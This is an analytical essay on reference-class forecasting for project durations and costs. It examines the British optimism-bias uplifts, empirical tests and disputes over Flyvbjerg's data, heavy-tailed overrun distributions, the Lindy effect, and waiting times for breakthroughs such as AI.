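In 2003 the British Treasury revised the *Green Book*, its manual for appraising public spending. It told appraisers to correct their estimates of costs, benefits and durations for optimism, using data from past projects. The Department for Transport hired Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi to work out the corrections for costs, and in the summer of 2004 the department and the Treasury adopted the method for large transport projects. Flyvbjerg calls this the method's first practical use. He and others had by then reviewed several hundred transport forecasts without finding one that started from a reference class.

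In the British version, the class consists of percentage overruns instead of raw costs or durations. Let *Q*(*p*) be the smallest overrun that at least a share *p* of past projects did not exceed. The forecast with a chance *p* of being enough is then

plan × (1 + *Q*(*p*))

and *Q*(*p*) is the uplift. For schedules, 1 + *Q*(*p*) is a quantile of the lead-time ratio. The uplift stretches every plan in the class by the same proportion, so a plan twice as long yields a forecast twice as long. It removes optimism that the planners share but, unlike Kahneman and Tversky's formula, does nothing about a single plan that is far out of line with the others.

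### From a ten-year plan to a date

The consultancy Oxford Global Projects calculated schedule uplifts for nuclear projects in *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019). A Swiss energy foundation had asked for a check on the plans for Switzerland's deep repository for radioactive waste. The reference class contained 200 finished projects: 177 nuclear power plants and 23 waste stores. The consultants measured each schedule from the decision to build and sorted the overruns from smallest to largest.

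Half of the projects overran by 40% or less, and about 80% overran by 100% or less (104% in the detailed table). A project planned to take ten years therefore has an even chance of being finished within 14 years and an 80% chance within about 20. For a 90% chance, the planner would have to allow 24.5 years. The longest delay was 2,200%, which means the project took 23 times its planned duration.

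Moving from 10 years to 14 corrects the planners' usual optimism, and moving from 14 to 20 adds a safety margin. A government that has to promise an opening date may well want the 20-year figure (the P80), which it should expect to beat four times in five. As a central forecast, 20 years is too late, because half of such projects finish within 14 years. Anyone who applies an uplift should therefore state which quantile it is meant to reach and know which quantile the original plan was meant to be.

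The same consultancy updated the British uplifts in *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020). The 2004 guidance had covered only building costs, and the update added schedules. The table applies the update's figures and those for nuclear projects to a ten-year plan. The update's figures start from the approval of the full business case.

| Class | Finished projects | P50 uplift | P80 uplift | P50 (years) | P80 (years) |
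|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 200 | 40% | 104% | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| Rail | 133 | 20% | 61% | 12.0 | 16.1 |
| Roads | 340 | 11% | 57% | 11.1 | 15.7 |
| Bridges and tunnels | 54 | 4% | 40% | 10.4 | 14.0 |
| Buildings | 112 | 5% | 68% | 10.5 | 16.8 |
| IT | 1,318 | 0% | 58% | 10.0 | 15.8 |

The median IT project did not overrun, so the planners were not optimistic by that measure, but one in five projects overran by more than 58%. A large P80 uplift can therefore come from a wide spread of outcomes alone. The update also gives average overruns, including 28% for IT schedules, but it leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of cases when calculating them. This trimming understates the true mean, especially when overruns follow a power law.

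All these figures measure how wrong the plans for finished projects were. Forecasts based on them would be accurate for new projects only if new plans were wrong to the same degree. Testing this requires forecasting projects outside the class and comparing the forecasts with what happened.

### Tests on durations

Few studies have tested how well reference-class forecasting predicts time. Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016), in *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, compared it with Monte Carlo simulation and earned value management on data from real construction projects. Monte Carlo simulation is the remedy for merge bias in PERT, and earned value management extrapolates from the progress and spending so far. Reference-class forecasting had the smallest percentage errors for both time and cost. Batselier and Vanhoucke tried four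 reference classes, from construction in general to projects of the same company, and the narrowest class gave the most accurate cost forecasts.

The British update gives the sample as 56 projects, but *Reference class forecasting* (2025), a review of 61 papers on the method by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, gives it as one. If the review is right, the comparison is little more than a worked example. The method also produced more stable forecasts, but this doesn't show that they were accurate, because any forecast that nobody revises during the project is perfectly stable.

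In *Reference Class Forecasting to improve time and cost forecasts*, Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam asked 76 project managers in Belgium and Italy which properties make projects similar, then used the best six to build classes from 52 real projects. Correcting forecasts with these classes improved accuracy by an average of 4.3 percentage points for time and 2.6 for cost. The gain for time was 2.2 points when one property defined the class, 6.9 with five and 6.6 with six. In the full paper, *Practical application of reference class forecasting for cost and time estimations* (2021), Servranckx and colleagues checked accuracy by cross-validation, which means testing on projects left out when building the class.

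These gains are modest, and they disappeared when the uplift also accounted for the variance of past errors. Time forecasts were then 6.4 points less accurate than uncorrected ones, and cost forecasts were 4.1 points less accurate. Servranckx and colleagues suspect that this version made the forecasts too pessimistic. The best result is also based on little data. Even if each of five properties divided projects into only two groups, there would be 32 possible classes for 52 projects.

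The British update cites further evidence on schedules from offshore wind farms. Koch and Søndergaard used nine British farms as a reference class for the London Array and concluded that extending its schedule by 30% would make finishing on time much more likely. Any extension would make finishing on time more likely, so this finding does not show whether 30% was the right amount.

Some evidence comes from outside project management. Chang and colleagues, whose study the update also describes, gave political forecasters a short training in probabilistic reasoning. Among 399 forecasters, those with the training were more accurate, and using comparison classes and base rates (how often such events happen) contributed most. The forecasters did not control the events they predicted, so their task resembles forecasting an invention more than planning a road does. But the training also included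 other advice, and predicting political events is different from estimating how long something will take.

### Tests on costs

Bayram and Al-Jibouri ran the clearest test on unseen projects, using 420 finished public buildings in Turkey. In *Efficacy of Estimation Methods in Forecasting Building Projects’ Costs*, they built their models on 316 of the projects and forecast the final costs of the other 104. Reference-class forecasting and regression were generally more accurate than the other methods, which included neural networks. Reference-class forecasting did best when the only estimate was a rough one based on floor area, but simple regression and one kind of neural network did better once a detailed design existed.

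In *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's major roadworks projects*, Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok (2016) collected records of 25 large road projects in Hong Kong, 18 of which had usable early cost estimates. For each of the 18, they tested whether an uplift calculated from the other 17 would have covered its overrun. The P50 uplift was enough for 9 projects and the P80 uplift for 14, or 78%. They concluded that the reference class was robust.

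The P50 result, however, could not have come out differently. Removing any of the nine lowest of the 18 overruns leaves the original tenth lowest as the median, which is higher than the one removed. Removing any of the nine highest leaves the ninth lowest as the median, which is lower than the one removed. So the P50 uplift covers exactly nine projects whatever the overruns are, as long as the middle two differ. By the same reasoning, the P80 uplift, as they calculated it, had to cover 13 or 14. The check shows that they did the arithmetic correctly, but testing the uplifts would require data from later projects.

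For the earliest estimates, the schedule uplifts for the Hong Kong roads were 26% at P50 and 75% at P80. The study includes no corresponding check of these uplifts, and such a check would have had the same defect.

Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, examined forecasts that governments had used in practice. The sample included 39 large British transport projects approved after the method became compulsory and completed before 2019. Their average cost overrun was 5%, compared with 38% in an earlier Treasury review of 50 large public projects. Each budget was meant to have a 50% chance of being sufficient, and 62% of the projects stayed within budget. With 39 projects, a share at least that high would occur about one time in ten if the true chance were 50%, so the budgets were set at roughly the intended level. Individual projects still ranged from 58% under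 budget to 176% over.

Park also examined 68 American transport projects whose budgets planners had set by simulation to be sufficient 70% of the time. Only 53% stayed within budget, a shortfall too large to attribute to chance. This comparison makes it less likely that cost forecasting improved everywhere after 2003. Other differences between the two countries could still explain the contrast, and the earlier British review covered other public projects besides transport. Park counted only completed projects. A higher budget also reduces the measured overrun even if the project costs the same, so the drop from 38% to 5% is evidence of better forecasts, not cheaper construction. Nobody has made a similar comparison for schedules. Park notes that the Treasury requires the method for durations too, but the Department for Transport has applied it only to costs.

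An Australian road authority seems to have overcorrected. Its estimators added an allowance from a range based on past projects (10–20% for a detailed estimate) and checked the result against historical data. *The accuracy of hybrid estimating approaches* (Liu, Wehbe and Sisovic, 2010) compared this mixture of reference classes and fixed allowances with two alternatives. In risk-based estimating, experts assign a range to each cost component and a simulation adds up the ranges. The last column of the table combines the average error and the spread into one typical error.

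| Method | Projects | Average cost error | Standard deviation | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed method (roads) | 36 | −9.7% | 14.5 | about 17% |
| Fixed allowance (construction) | 38 | +3.9% | 10.1 | about 11% |
| Risk-based estimating (water) | 11 | −3.5% | 6.0 | about 7% |

A negative error means that the project cost less than its estimate. Liu and colleagues call the mixed method more accurate than the fixed allowance because its projects were more likely to come in under budget. But its estimates were further from the actual costs on average, and more scattered. The comparison is rough because the projects were of different kinds and the figures for fixed allowances came from questionnaires that about a fifth of the project managers returned.

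Cantarelli and colleagues found generally favourable results for reference-class forecasting in the literature, with several exceptions. Fridgeirsson saw no pressing reason for Iceland's road administration to adopt the method, since the agency's forecasts were already accurate. Themsen followed a Danish public project costing billions of kroner and found no improvement in its estimates. In a study of nine American nuclear plants awaiting or undergoing demolition, traditional estimates could do better at moderate levels of certainty, and reference-class forecasts at high levels. Jenkins and colleagues applied the method to 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank and found that it would have stopped some bad dams, but also some that turned out to be worth building.

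### The dispute over Flyvbjerg's data

Flyvbjerg bases his case for reference-class forecasting on a large collection of transport projects, with average cost overruns of 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels and 20% for roads. He argues that honest technical errors would average out near zero and shrink as forecasting methods improve. Over 70 years, the overruns neither averaged near zero nor shrank, so he blames optimism and deliberate misrepresentation.

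Peter Love and colleagues dispute this in work that Cantarelli and colleagues summarise. Love's group attributes overruns mainly to complexity, uncertainty and the limits of human foresight, and points out that some estimators are too pessimistic. Large projects also have teams of estimators, who may correct one another, whereas the experiments on optimism mostly tested individuals.

Flyvbjerg's inference from the averages is weak, because skewness alone can make the average overrun positive, as it did for the pipelines. IT projects in the British update overran their costs by 42% on average but by 0% at the median. For rail, though, the median cost overrun was 19%, which skewness can't explain if planners meant their estimates as medians. Still, the uplift works whether past estimates were low because of optimism, lies or bad ground, provided that the next estimate is low for similar reasons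 and to a similar degree.

The size of an overrun depends on which estimate is used as the baseline. For Hong Kong roads, the P50 schedule uplift was 26% when measured from the earliest official estimate, but 8% from the estimate made just before tendering. The P50 cost uplift fell from 13% to slightly below zero. Critics and advocates of reference-class forecasting can therefore each choose a baseline that favors their case. The usual reply is to measure from the estimate that informed the decision to build. Flyvbjerg and colleagues chose the earliest stage for their international comparison because Hong Kong rarely abandons a project after that stage.

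That reply is sound as long as planners apply each uplift to an estimate from the same stage, but the data for some stages can be poor. In the British update, the P80 schedule uplift at the strategic outline stage is exactly 12 percentage points above the full business case uplift in all six classes. At the next stage, the outline business case, the uplift is exactly 17 points above the full business case uplift in five of the six. Separate records of roads, software and trains are very unlikely to produce identical differences, so the figures probably reflect one common adjustment.

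Flyvbjerg's database is now part of the one held by Oxford Global Projects, which makes reference-class forecasts for clients and also wrote the British government's review of how well they work. Outsiders therefore have good reason to check the data. The update contains some visible slips. One table gives the average overrun in the running costs of roads as 70% and another gives it as 23%, and the list of projects behind these figures includes Atlanta's metro among the roads.

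Missing projects are a more serious problem. For the nuclear study, the consultants looked into 87 waste stores and research facilities, but only 23 waste stores entered the schedule class. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that badly run projects tend to leave worse records, so the available data probably understate overruns. That is plausible, and it would mean that the uplifts are too low, but a forecaster still wouldn't know by how much.

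The choice of reference class can change a forecast substantially. For an IT project planned to take two years, the update's international class gives a P50 of 24 months and a P80 of 38 months. The 36 British projects in the same data give a P50 of 36 months and a P80 of 58 months. Both classes meet the consultants' own minimum of 20 projects, and a British official could defend using either.

Advocates reply that statistical tests can show whether two groups belong together. The consultants pooled waste stores with power plants after such tests found no significant difference between them. But with only 9 and 14 waste stores of the two types, the tests could easily have missed a real difference, even though the median delays of 40% and 41% are similar. A minimum of 20 projects is also low for estimating a P80, because the 95% confidence interval for the true P80 then runs from the thirteenth-lowest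 overrun to the highest. Newer versions of the method weight past projects by their similarity to the new one. This avoids an all-or-nothing choice of class, but someone still has to decide what counts as similar.

People may spend an allowance because it is there, an effect known as Parkinson's law. Flyvbjerg and colleagues respond that half of the Hong Kong projects cost less than their early estimates even before any allowance was added. They also suggest dividing control of the money. The contract manager might hold a reserve of 10%, the project manager another 10%, and the government a further 20% for all its projects together.

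This answer works better for money than for time. A government can move unspent money from one road project to another, but it can't transfer the months saved on a bridge to a tunnel that is running late. And if a team slows down to fill a longer schedule, the forecast will seem accurate because it helped cause the delay.

**Surprises.** Love and colleagues, along with Pinto, object that no distribution can cover events that nobody foresaw. The nuclear study argues instead that past outcomes already include the effects of surprises nobody had listed. Both are partly right. A reference class of finished tunnels includes delays like that of Bertha, Seattle's tunnel-boring machine, but, as Flyvbjerg concedes, it can't reflect an event more extreme than any in the record.

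### When a reference class is usable

The evidence for the method is strongest where forecasters had many finished cases, a common unit, an existing plan to correct, and a stable process. The Turkish test met all four conditions. It used hundreds of finished public buildings in one country, each with an official estimate and a final cost.

Measuring overruns as percentages lets a three-year project and a ten-year project share a class. That is fair only if longer projects don't overrun by a larger percentage. In the British update, transport projects planned to last three years overran their budgets by about 13%, those planned for five years by 20%, and those planned for ten years by 30%. The trend was no longer statistically significant once the consultants allowed for project type. They tested for this trend in costs but not in schedules, so applying schedule overruns from a class of mostly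 shorter projects to a ten-year plan rests partly on an assumption.

Forecasters also need a plan before they can apply an uplift. The ten-year plan for a nuclear plant is based on a design, a site and a sequence of work, and the uplift keeps that information while correcting for the planners' usual optimism. A forecaster without a plan has to use the raw durations of other projects, as the curriculum expert did. Multiplying a casual guess by 1.4 because nuclear engineers are typically 40% too optimistic would make little sense, since the guess may have different errors.

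Finally, the relation between plans and outcomes has to stay stable over time. Hong Kong introduced a new way of estimating risk in 1993 and its cost forecasts appear to have improved, so Flyvbjerg and colleagues excluded projects that began earlier. They also quote a British transport official who said in 2012 that project costs were now under control and that the uplifts had become too high. If planners learn from the uplift, or promoters learn to anticipate it, past overruns no longer reliably predict new ones. Cost overruns on nuclear power plants, by contrast, did not shrink over time.

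Flyvbjerg recommends the method especially for projects that are new to an organisation but use familiar technology, such as a city's first metro, since other cities have built many. An unfamiliar technology may have no finished projects to compare with. Nobody has built a fusion power plant, for example, so Brown, Lux and Cowan, whose work Cantarelli and colleagues review, suggest using other projects of similar novelty and complexity as the reference class. The forecast then depends largely on which projects the forecaster considers similar, and the same is true of forecasts for AGI.

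## Heavy-tailed durations

PERT assumes that no task takes longer than its pessimistic time, and an uplift can't reflect a delay longer than any in the reference class. These limits matter more when the distribution of durations has a heavy upper tail, meaning that very long durations become rare only slowly. A large part of the average delay can then lie beyond the limits, whereas hardly any does when the tail is light.

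### Light and heavy tails

Let *S*(*t*) be the chance that a project takes longer than *t*. A tail is light if *S*(*t*) falls at least as fast as an exponential, and heavy if it falls more slowly than any exponential. PERT's beta distribution has no tail at all. The exponential distribution, *S*(*t*) = e^(−*kt*), is the borderline case. The lognormal has a heavy tail, and so does the Pareto distribution, which is a power law from its minimum *t*₀ upwards:

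*S*(*t*) = (*t*₀/*t*)^*a*

The exponent *a* sets how heavy the tail is. With *a* = 2, doubling the duration divides the chance of exceeding it by four, however long the duration is.

| Distribution | Chance of exceeding 3 × median | 10 × median | 100 × median |
|---|---|---|---|
| PERT beta (2, 4 and 12 months) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exponential | 12.5% | 0.1% | practically 0 |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 13.6% | 1.1% | 1 in 480,000 |
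| Pareto, *a* = 2 | 5.6% | 0.5% | 1 in 20,000 |
| Pareto, *a* = 1 | 16.7% | 5% | 1 in 200 |

Which distribution gives the higher chance of a long duration can depend on the threshold. For durations over ten times the median, this lognormal gives a higher chance than the Pareto with *a* = 2, but for durations over a hundred times the median, the Pareto's chance is 24 times as high as the lognormal's.

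For a power law, the variance is infinite if *a* is 2 or less, and the mean is infinite if *a* is 1 or less. If *a* is above 1, the mean of a Pareto is *a* · *t*₀/(*a* − 1). At exactly 1, durations between 10 and 100 years add as much to the mean as those between 1 and 10, as do those between 100 and 1,000, and so on, so the total grows without limit. Every project still finishes, but the sample average doesn't converge as the sample grows. A lognormal always has a finite mean and variance, although they can be very large.

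Here *a* always means the survival exponent, the one in the formula for *S*(*t*). Many studies instead quote the exponent of the probability density, which is higher by one. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), whose procedure for fitting power laws has become standard, use the density exponent in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*.

### How late IT projects run

*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) is the largest study of such tails in project data. It covers 5,392 IT projects completed between 2002 and 2014. About half came from companies (29 of the 367 approached agreed to take part), and the rest came from US government agencies through freedom-of-information requests. Cost data existed for 4,677 projects and schedule data for 962.

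A power law fitted to the lead-time ratios above 1.08 has a density exponent of 3.3, so *a* is 2.3. For a project in that tail, the chance that its ratio exceeds *x* is (1.08/*x*)^2.3. About 24% of these late projects should take more than twice as long as planned, 10% more than three times as long, and 0.6% more than ten times as long. If half of projects are in the tail, about 5% of all projects take more than three times as long as planned.

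Costs have a much heavier tail. The median project cost what its planners had estimated, but the mean ratio of actual to estimated cost was 1.8, and the highest was 280, for a small software job that was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000. The table compares the two fitted tails, and its last three rows follow from the exponents.

| | Schedule | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio at which the tail starts | 1.08 | 2.0 |
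| Survival exponent (*a*) | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Chance of exceeding ten times that ratio | 0.5% | 5% |
| Mean ratio within the tail | 1.9 | 8.7 |
| Variance | finite | infinite |

Schedule overruns plausibly have a lighter tail than cost overruns. A cheap job can cost 280 times its budget, but a three-year project can't take 280 times as long as planned, because that would be 840 years. The nuclear projects in *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* also had a less heavy tail for delays than for costs.

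Flyvbjerg and colleagues go further and conclude that the cost overruns of IT projects have no finite mean. When they started the fit at any ratio between 7.1 and 18.8, the density exponent fell below 2, which would make the mean infinite. But the exponent is above 2 when the fit starts at 2.0, and it is no longer below 2 when the fit starts above 18.8. Whether the mean is finite depends on the tail at arbitrarily large overruns, so this evidence can't settle the question. The study also reports the size of the cost tail inconsistently, as 26.5% of the observations and as 495 projects, which is only 10.6% of the 4,677 observations.

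Terminated projects are missing from the data because organisations seldom record final figures for them. Flyvbjerg and colleagues expect that including these projects would make the performance record worse. They also suspect that firms willing to share data run their projects better than others. Both omissions would make the fitted tails lighter than the true ones.

### A lognormal or a power law?

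Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that a power law fitted costs clearly better than a lognormal did. For schedules, they report only that the data passed a test of consistency with a power law, so the lognormal remains a serious candidate. It fitted the task times that Trietsch and colleagues analysed, and also the schedule ratios of 106 projects at one software company, which Little studied in 2006. On average, those projects took about twice as long as estimated.

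A lognormal is hard to tell from a power law because the two look alike over any limited range. On a plot of *S*(*t*) with logarithmic scales on both axes, a power law is a straight line and a lognormal is a curve that gradually steepens. With a log-standard deviation of 2, the lognormal's slope changes only from −0.8 to −1.2 between 7 and 55 times the median. Only 2% of cases exceed 55 times the median, so a sample of 100 would contain about two of them, too few to show the bend.

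Clauset and colleagues tested their method on artificial data drawn from a lognormal, an exponential and a power law. With 100 observations or fewer, it couldn't rule out a power law for any of the three. They also examined 24 real data sets that others had described as following power laws, including the sizes of cities and the severity of wars. Seventeen were consistent with a power law, but the researchers could rule out a lognormal for only one of the 24. *Scale-free networks are rare* (2018) found that a lognormal fitted the numbers of connections in networks at least as well as a power law in 88% of the data sets.

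The choice of distribution makes little difference within the range of the data but can make an enormous difference beyond it. The table compares the project's lognormal distribution (median 4 years, σ = 1) with one that is identical up to the median and then follows a power law with the same P90.

| | Lognormal (years) | Power-law upper half, *a* = 1.26 (years) |
|---|---|---|
| P50 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
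| P80 | 9.3 | 8.3 |
| P90 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| P95 | 20.7 | 25.0 |
| P99 | 41 | 90 |
| P99.9 | 88 | 564 |
| Mean | 6.6 | 10.9 |

A forecaster with twenty past cases could not tell which column is right. The means differ by 65%, although the P80s differ by only about a year.

Real tails often fall off sooner than either curve does. Clauset and colleagues found that a power law with an exponential cut-off fitted almost half of the 24 data sets better than a pure power law. In projects, the cut-off may occur because sponsors cancel work that has run too late.

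### Where heavy tails come from

Flyvbjerg and colleagues attribute the tail to dependence between the parts of an IT system. A fault in one component forces changes in the components connected to it, which can force further changes. They simulated systems of 300 components. About half the components had no dependents, most of the rest had between one and five, one had 25, and one had 75. In each run, one random component overran, and the overrun spread at full size to every component that depended on it, directly or indirectly. In 5,000 runs, the total cost ratios above 28.7 resembled a power law with a density exponent of 2.5.

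The simulation shows that dependence can turn one fault into a large overrun, but it is weak evidence that dependence produced the tail in the real data. Extreme overruns were possible from the start because the first component's overrun could be anything up to 280 times its cost, a figure taken from the real data. No simulated project could exceed that ratio, whereas a true power law has no upper limit. The test of fit gave a *p*-value of 0.07, which Flyvbjerg and colleagues accepted, but Clauset and colleagues recommend ruling out a power law when the value is 0.1 or less. The real cost tail also starts at a ratio of 2, far below the simulated tail's 28.7.

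A second explanation starts from tasks whose delays already have heavy tails. Vazquez (2022), in *From subexponential distributions to black swan dominance*, applies a theorem about adding such delays. If *n* independent delays have the same heavy-tailed distribution, of a kind that includes both the lognormal and the power law, then for large *x*

chance that the total exceeds *x* ≈ *n* · *S*(*x*) ≈ chance that the largest exceeds *x*

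When task durations are heavy-tailed, a very long total delay is almost always due to one very long delay rather than many moderate ones. Most scheduling software uses a light-tailed triangular distribution for three-point estimates. The sum of ten such tasks is already close to a normal curve, so an extreme total is practically impossible under this model.

Vazquez (2023), in *Emerge of scaling in project schedules*, used this result to derive a distribution for the delay of a whole project. The argument has three steps:

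1. The project is less than *z* late only if no task is late by more than *z* plus its slack, the time it can slip without delaying anything else. The chance of this is the product of the chances for all the tasks.
2. In his simulations, setting the slack to zero made no noticeable difference, so the project's delay is roughly the largest delay of any task.
3. Extreme-value theory describes the largest of many random values. Vazquez takes the limit to be exp(−(*z*_c/*z*)^(1/*s*)), where *z*_c is a typical delay for the project and *s* sets the shape.

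For long delays, this is a power law with *a* = 1/*s*. Vazquez calls it a mathematical proof of reference-class forecasting, because delays in different projects would follow the same curve once each was divided by its own *z*_c. He knows of no argument for dividing delays by the planned duration, as is done for uplifts. In his model, *z*_c depends instead on the number of tasks and the length of the longest one.

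The third step fails when task delays are lognormal, the case Vazquez considers most realistic. He sets *s* to 1 for these delays, which would give projects an infinite average delay. But Piterbarg and Scherbakova (2020), in *On accompanying measures and asymptotic expansions in limit theorems*, note that this limit applies only to distributions that already have power-law-type tails, which a lognormal lacks. The chance that the largest of *N* lognormal delays exceeds *z* is at most *N* times the chance that a single delay does, so the largest delay has a finite average. The derivation therefore shows only how a project inherits a power law from tasks that already have one.

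A power law might still come from the mix of long and short tasks. In 118 construction schedules, Vazquez found that planned task lengths above 10 days followed a power law with *a* around 1.5. If delays are proportional to planned lengths, they would have a similar tail, with a finite mean. But his model's forecasts are hard to accept. It gives one of the construction projects a 95% chance of finishing at least 42 years late, and another a 95% chance of finishing at least 13 years late. By comparison, the median building project in the British uplift data overran its schedule by 5%.

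### How much longer, after a long wait

Suppose a project is still unfinished at time *t*. The expected remaining time is the area under *S* beyond *t*, divided by *S*(*t*). For an exponential it is always 1/*k*, because the chance of finishing in the next year is the same whatever has gone before. For a Pareto with *a* above 1, once *t* has passed the minimum,

expected remaining time = [*t*₀^*a* · *t*^(1−*a*)/(*a* − 1)] ÷ (*t*₀/*t*)^*a* = *t*/(*a* − 1)

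The expected remaining time therefore grows in proportion to the elapsed time. It is half the elapsed time when *a* = 3, equal to it when *a* = 2, and twice as long when *a* = 1.5. The table compares three distributions that start with a mean of 6.6 years.

| Years already waited | Exponential | Lognormal (median 4, σ = 1) | Pareto (*a* = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| 4 | 6.6 | 7.1 | 4.0 |
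| 10 | 6.6 | 9.6 | 10.0 |
| 20 | 6.6 | 13.3 | 20.0 |
| 40 | 6.6 | 19.7 | 40.0 |

The reason is the hazard rate, the chance of finishing in the next short period if the project is still unfinished. It is constant for an exponential and falls as *a*/*t* for a Pareto. For a lognormal it rises to a peak, after about two and a half years in this example, and then falls. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) makes the same point about the lognormal in a study of how long stored facts stay current.

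A forecaster who says "ten more years" and repeats it ten years later may therefore be forecasting correctly rather than making excuses. If the duration is exponential with a mean of ten years, the forecast should stay the same, and if it has a Pareto tail, the later forecast should be longer than the first. For the late IT projects, *a* is 2.3, so a project planned for a year and unfinished after two would need another 1.5 years on average, with a median of 0.7. If it is still unfinished after three years, the mean rises to 2.3 years and the median to 1.1.

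Statisticians call this pattern the Lindy effect, after a New York delicatessen where, according to a 1964 article, people discussed how long comedians' careers would last. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) traces the idea from there to Benoît Mandelbrot and Nassim Taleb, who applied it to authors' collected works and to books in print. A long life is a success in those cases, but for someone awaiting a milestone, the "life" is the wait until it arrives.

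Some writers use "Lindy's law" to mean only that the expected remaining time grows with age, which holds for any distribution with a falling hazard rate. Others mean that it equals the age. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) adapts a proof by Eliazar that if the expected remaining time is always *p* times the age, the distribution must be a power law with tail exponent *a* = 1 + 1/*p*. The mean remaining time equals the age if *a* is 2, while the median equals it if *a* is 1, which makes the mean infinite. Ord notes that the mean and median versions can't both be true.

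The effect doesn't require that anything becomes harder as time passes. Ord shows that it also arises when the hazard rate is constant but unknown. Suppose a milestone is equally likely to be an easy one, with an average wait of 2 years, or a hard one, with an average wait of 20. The expected wait is 11 years. After five years without success, the chance that it is a hard one has risen to 90%, and the expected remaining wait is 18 years. Nothing about the milestone has changed, but the forecaster has learned that it is probably hard. In this example the remaining wait can never exceed 20 years. If the hazard rate could be any value from zero up to some maximum, with equal probability, the tail becomes a power law with *a* = 1. (The beta-geometric distribution is a similar model with one chance of success per year.)

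This can happen even while progress is speeding up. If the hazard rate rises in proportion to time, but its scale is unknown in the same way, Ord's formula gives a power law with *a* = 2. The effect disappears only if the hazard rate grows exponentially or faster. So a forecaster who is sure that a field is accelerating, but has little idea how hard the milestone is, should still expect a longer remaining wait if the milestone has already taken a long time.

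Over most of their range, the nuclear projects show little sign that the remaining time grows as a project runs longer. For a ten-year plan, half of the projects unfinished after 14 years finish within about another 5 years. For those unfinished after 20.4 years the figure is 4.1 years, and after 24.5 years it is 1.8. The mean remaining time at 24.5 years is much higher than this median because the longest delay in the class was 2,200%. Scaled to a ten-year plan, that project alone adds 10 years to the mean for the 20 projects still unfinished.

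A forecaster with no reference class might estimate the remaining time from the time already elapsed. The astrophysicist Richard Gott argued in 1993 that if we observe something at a random moment of its life, there is a 95% chance that its remaining life will be between 1/39 and 39 times its current age. Ord reports that 42 of the 44 Broadway plays running when Gott's paper appeared had closed by 2016, all within their predicted ranges. This is a modest achievement because the ranges are so wide. After a wait of ten years, the 95% range for the remaining wait would run from three months to 390 years.

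*Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* objects that forecasters usually know some relevant time scales and should use them. How long a new play runs, for instance, depends on its first reviews and on how long its producer will tolerate losses. Ord shows that if one asks at random moments, a forecast that the remaining time will equal the elapsed time is too high as often as too low. But this holds even for human lifespans, where the same rule predicts that a ninety-year-old will probably live to 180. People also tend to forecast a technology after a breakthrough rather than at a random moment, and that is when the elapsed time is least informative.

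### What heavy tails do to the correction methods

**PERT.** For the project with a power-law upper half, the true mean is 10.9 years. A planner who knows the exact distribution would get a PERT mean of 3.6 years from P10 and P90, 5.3 from P5 and P95, and 16.1 from P1 and P99. The formula also gives a standard deviation of between 2 and 15 years, which could be mistaken for a measure of risk, but the true standard deviation is infinite. Dividing the plan into many small tasks also helps less than usual. With 100 independent tasks, the typical error of the total is about 10 times that of one task if the tails are light, but about 20 times if *a* is 1.5.

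**Averages from small classes.** When the tail is heavy, a few cases contribute much of the average, and a small class usually contains none of them. With the IT exponents, the top 1% of projects in the tail account for 7% of total time and 35% of total cost, both measured as ratios to plan. A class of 20 has an 82% chance of including no project from that top 1%, so its average will usually be too low. This affects Kahneman and Tversky's formula, which moves a forecaster's guess towards the class average. A larger class gives a better average, but more extreme cases keep appearing as projects are added. By a formula from Flyvbjerg and colleagues, ten times as many projects make the largest cost ratio about six times as high and the largest schedule ratio nearly three times as high.

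Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, compares how quickly the averages of different distributions settle. The rates in his table imply that an average of about 90 Pareto cases with *a* = 2.25, close to the IT schedules, is as stable as an average of 30 cases from a normal distribution. With *a* = 1.25, close to the IT costs, it takes several thousand cases. (Taleb gives 543 cases for *a* = 3, but his shortcut formula overstates the number. By his definition, about 60 are enough.) A reference class of a hundred late projects may therefore give a usable average delay, but it gives almost no information about the average cost overrun.

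**Uplifts at extreme quantiles.** The nuclear class has 200 projects, so only ten lie above its P95 and two above its P99. Extrapolating from better-known quantiles doesn't predict the longest overrun on record. A power law through the uplifts at P80 (104%) and P95 (163%) implies that the worst of 200 projects would take about four times as long as planned, but the actual worst took 23 times as long. That project may have been a special case or an error in the records, but a government that wants 99% certainty can neither base an uplift on it nor exclude it without a reason.

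### What still works

The median depends only on how many projects finish later than it, not on how late they are. The same is true of P80 as long as the class has enough cases above it. Flyvbjerg and colleagues therefore recommend that studies of IT projects report medians and quartiles, and Ord considers the median and P90 of the remaining time safer than its mean. In the comparison of the lognormal with the power law, choosing the wrong distribution would shift the estimate of the mean by years but that of the P80 by only one year.

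A forecaster can estimate a typical lead-time ratio by averaging logarithms, even when the ordinary average is useless. The logarithm of a Pareto variable has an exponential distribution, whose tail is light enough for the average to settle quickly. Converting this typical value into a mean requires an assumption about the ratios' tail.

The most robust forecast is the chance of arrival by a stated date. In a class of 20 projects with an average of 14 years, replacing one ordinary project with one that took 230 years raises the average by about 11 years but changes the share finished within 15 years by at most five percentage points. The chance is also easy to update while a project is unfinished. With *a* = 2.3, an IT project planned for one year and unfinished after two has a 61% chance of finishing in its third year. If it is unfinished after four, its chance of finishing in the fifth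 is 40%. Unlike an average duration, a chance of arrival by a date still makes sense if some projects never finish.

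## Waiting times for breakthroughs that may never come

Unlike a tunnel, a breakthrough may have no design, and people can disagree about when work on it began. AI research could date from 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College founded the field, from the first digital computers in 1945, or from philosophers' attempts around 1650 to express reasoning in symbols. Tunnels almost always open once started, but work on a breakthrough may never succeed, as when alchemists tried for centuries to turn lead into gold.

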